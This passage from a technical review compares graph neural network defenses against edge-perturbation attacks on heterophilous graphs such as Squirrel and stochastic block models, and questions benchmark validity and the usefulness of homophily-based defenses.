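Lei and colleagues also tested two heterophilous graphs of Wikipedia pages, Chameleon and Squirrel, using the Min-Max attack to change 20 percent of the edges. EvenNet reached 52.9 percent accuracy on Chameleon and 33.2 percent on Squirrel, while an MLP reached 48.8 and 30.3 percent. An efficient version of GNNGuard did worse than the MLP on both, with 45.3 and 27.3 percent.

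Lei and colleagues took the small leads over the MLP on Squirrel under attack as a sign that the dataset's edges are almost useless. That doesn't fit their results without an attack, where a GCN reached 46.4 percent accuracy and the MLP 32.3 percent. Either the attack destroyed most of what the edges had contributed, or the GCN's accuracy without it was inflated.

The second possibility is serious because Squirrel contains duplicate nodes. If one copy is in the training set and another in the test set, a GNN can match them by their links and predict the same label. In *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* (2023), Oleg Platonov and colleagues criticized the usual heterophilous benchmarks and released a version of Squirrel without the duplicates. Results on the older version are therefore weak evidence of how useful heterophilous edges are.

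Gosch and colleagues used the cleaned version and computed every attack on the model under test. Their second heterophilous dataset consists of stochastic block models, artificial graphs in which the chance of a link depends only on the classes of the two nodes. They linked pairs from the same class with a probability of 0.15 percent and pairs from different classes with a probability of 0.63 percent, which gives a homophily of about 0.19. The table shows accuracy without an attack and under LR-BCD, the attack with per-node limits, at a budget of 25 percent.

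| Model | Squirrel, clean | Squirrel, attacked | Block models, clean | Block models, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 42.0% | 15.8% | 62.0% | 45.1% |
| GPRGNN | 40.0% | 28.4% | 86.5% | 59.6% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 37.8% | 33.8% | 85.5% | 67.0% |

GPRGNN can give direct neighbors a negative weight, so a link to one class counts as evidence for the other. This explains its large lead over the GCN on the clean block models. Adversarial training then added 5.4 points under attack on Squirrel and 7.4 on the block models. With only three splits and standard errors of three to five points, the gain on Squirrel could be chance.

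The table has no MLP, but its accuracy on the block models can be estimated. The centers of the two classes are 1.5 standard deviations apart, so the best possible classifier that uses only the features is right 77.3 percent of the time. The adversarially trained GPRGNN was less accurate than this at a budget of 10 percent, where it reached 72.1 percent, and at 25 percent. A trained MLP would be somewhat less accurate than the best possible classifier, but a user who expected such attacks would probably still have done better by ignoring the edges. The adversarially trained GPRGNN is more robust than the GCN here, but it didn't keep the benefit of using the graph, as it did on Cora-ML.

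### Can homophily still help a defense?

Homophily may be a sound assumption that the early defenses used badly, or attackers may be able to imitate any fixed property of genuine edges. Either could explain why the filters were broken.

The first theorem of Zhu and colleagues favors the first reading. If a harmful change to a homophilous graph has to increase heterophily, it must be detectable in the classes of the nodes, but those are what the defender is trying to predict. Jaccard-GCN and GNNGuard use the features instead, and the attacks in the 2022 study succeeded by linking papers that had words in common but belonged to different classes.

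To succeed against GNNGuard, attacks had to link nodes that were more similar, and these nodes also shared a class more often. GNNGuard still performed worse than the undefended GCN under global evasion attacks.

More recent work tries to avoid a fixed assumption about whether linked nodes are similar. *GJDNet*, the 2026 defense by Cui and colleagues, flags both unusually similar and unusually dissimilar neighbors, because Min-Max made neighbors less similar in homophilous graphs and more similar in heterophilous ones. The effect on heterophilous graphs is doubtful as a general rule, since Zhu and colleagues found that about two thirds of Nettack's effective changes to Snap, a heterophilous graph, made it more heterophilous. The two findings can both be correct, because Cui and colleagues measured feature similarity under Min-Max, while Zhu and colleagues counted classes under Nettack. If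 they are, the effect is specific to Min-Max, much as leaving the large singular values untouched was specific to Nettack.

The second reading therefore explains the failures better, except that a node's own features are also a fixed source of information, and an edge attacker can't imitate or alter them. By relying on them, a defense can stay at least about as accurate as an MLP. To do better than an MLP, the network has to rely on some edges, and the best evidence that it can do better under adaptive attacks comes from homophilous citation graphs. Adaptive tests are still rare on heterophilous graphs, and the block models suggest that even the accuracy of an MLP is hard to maintain there.
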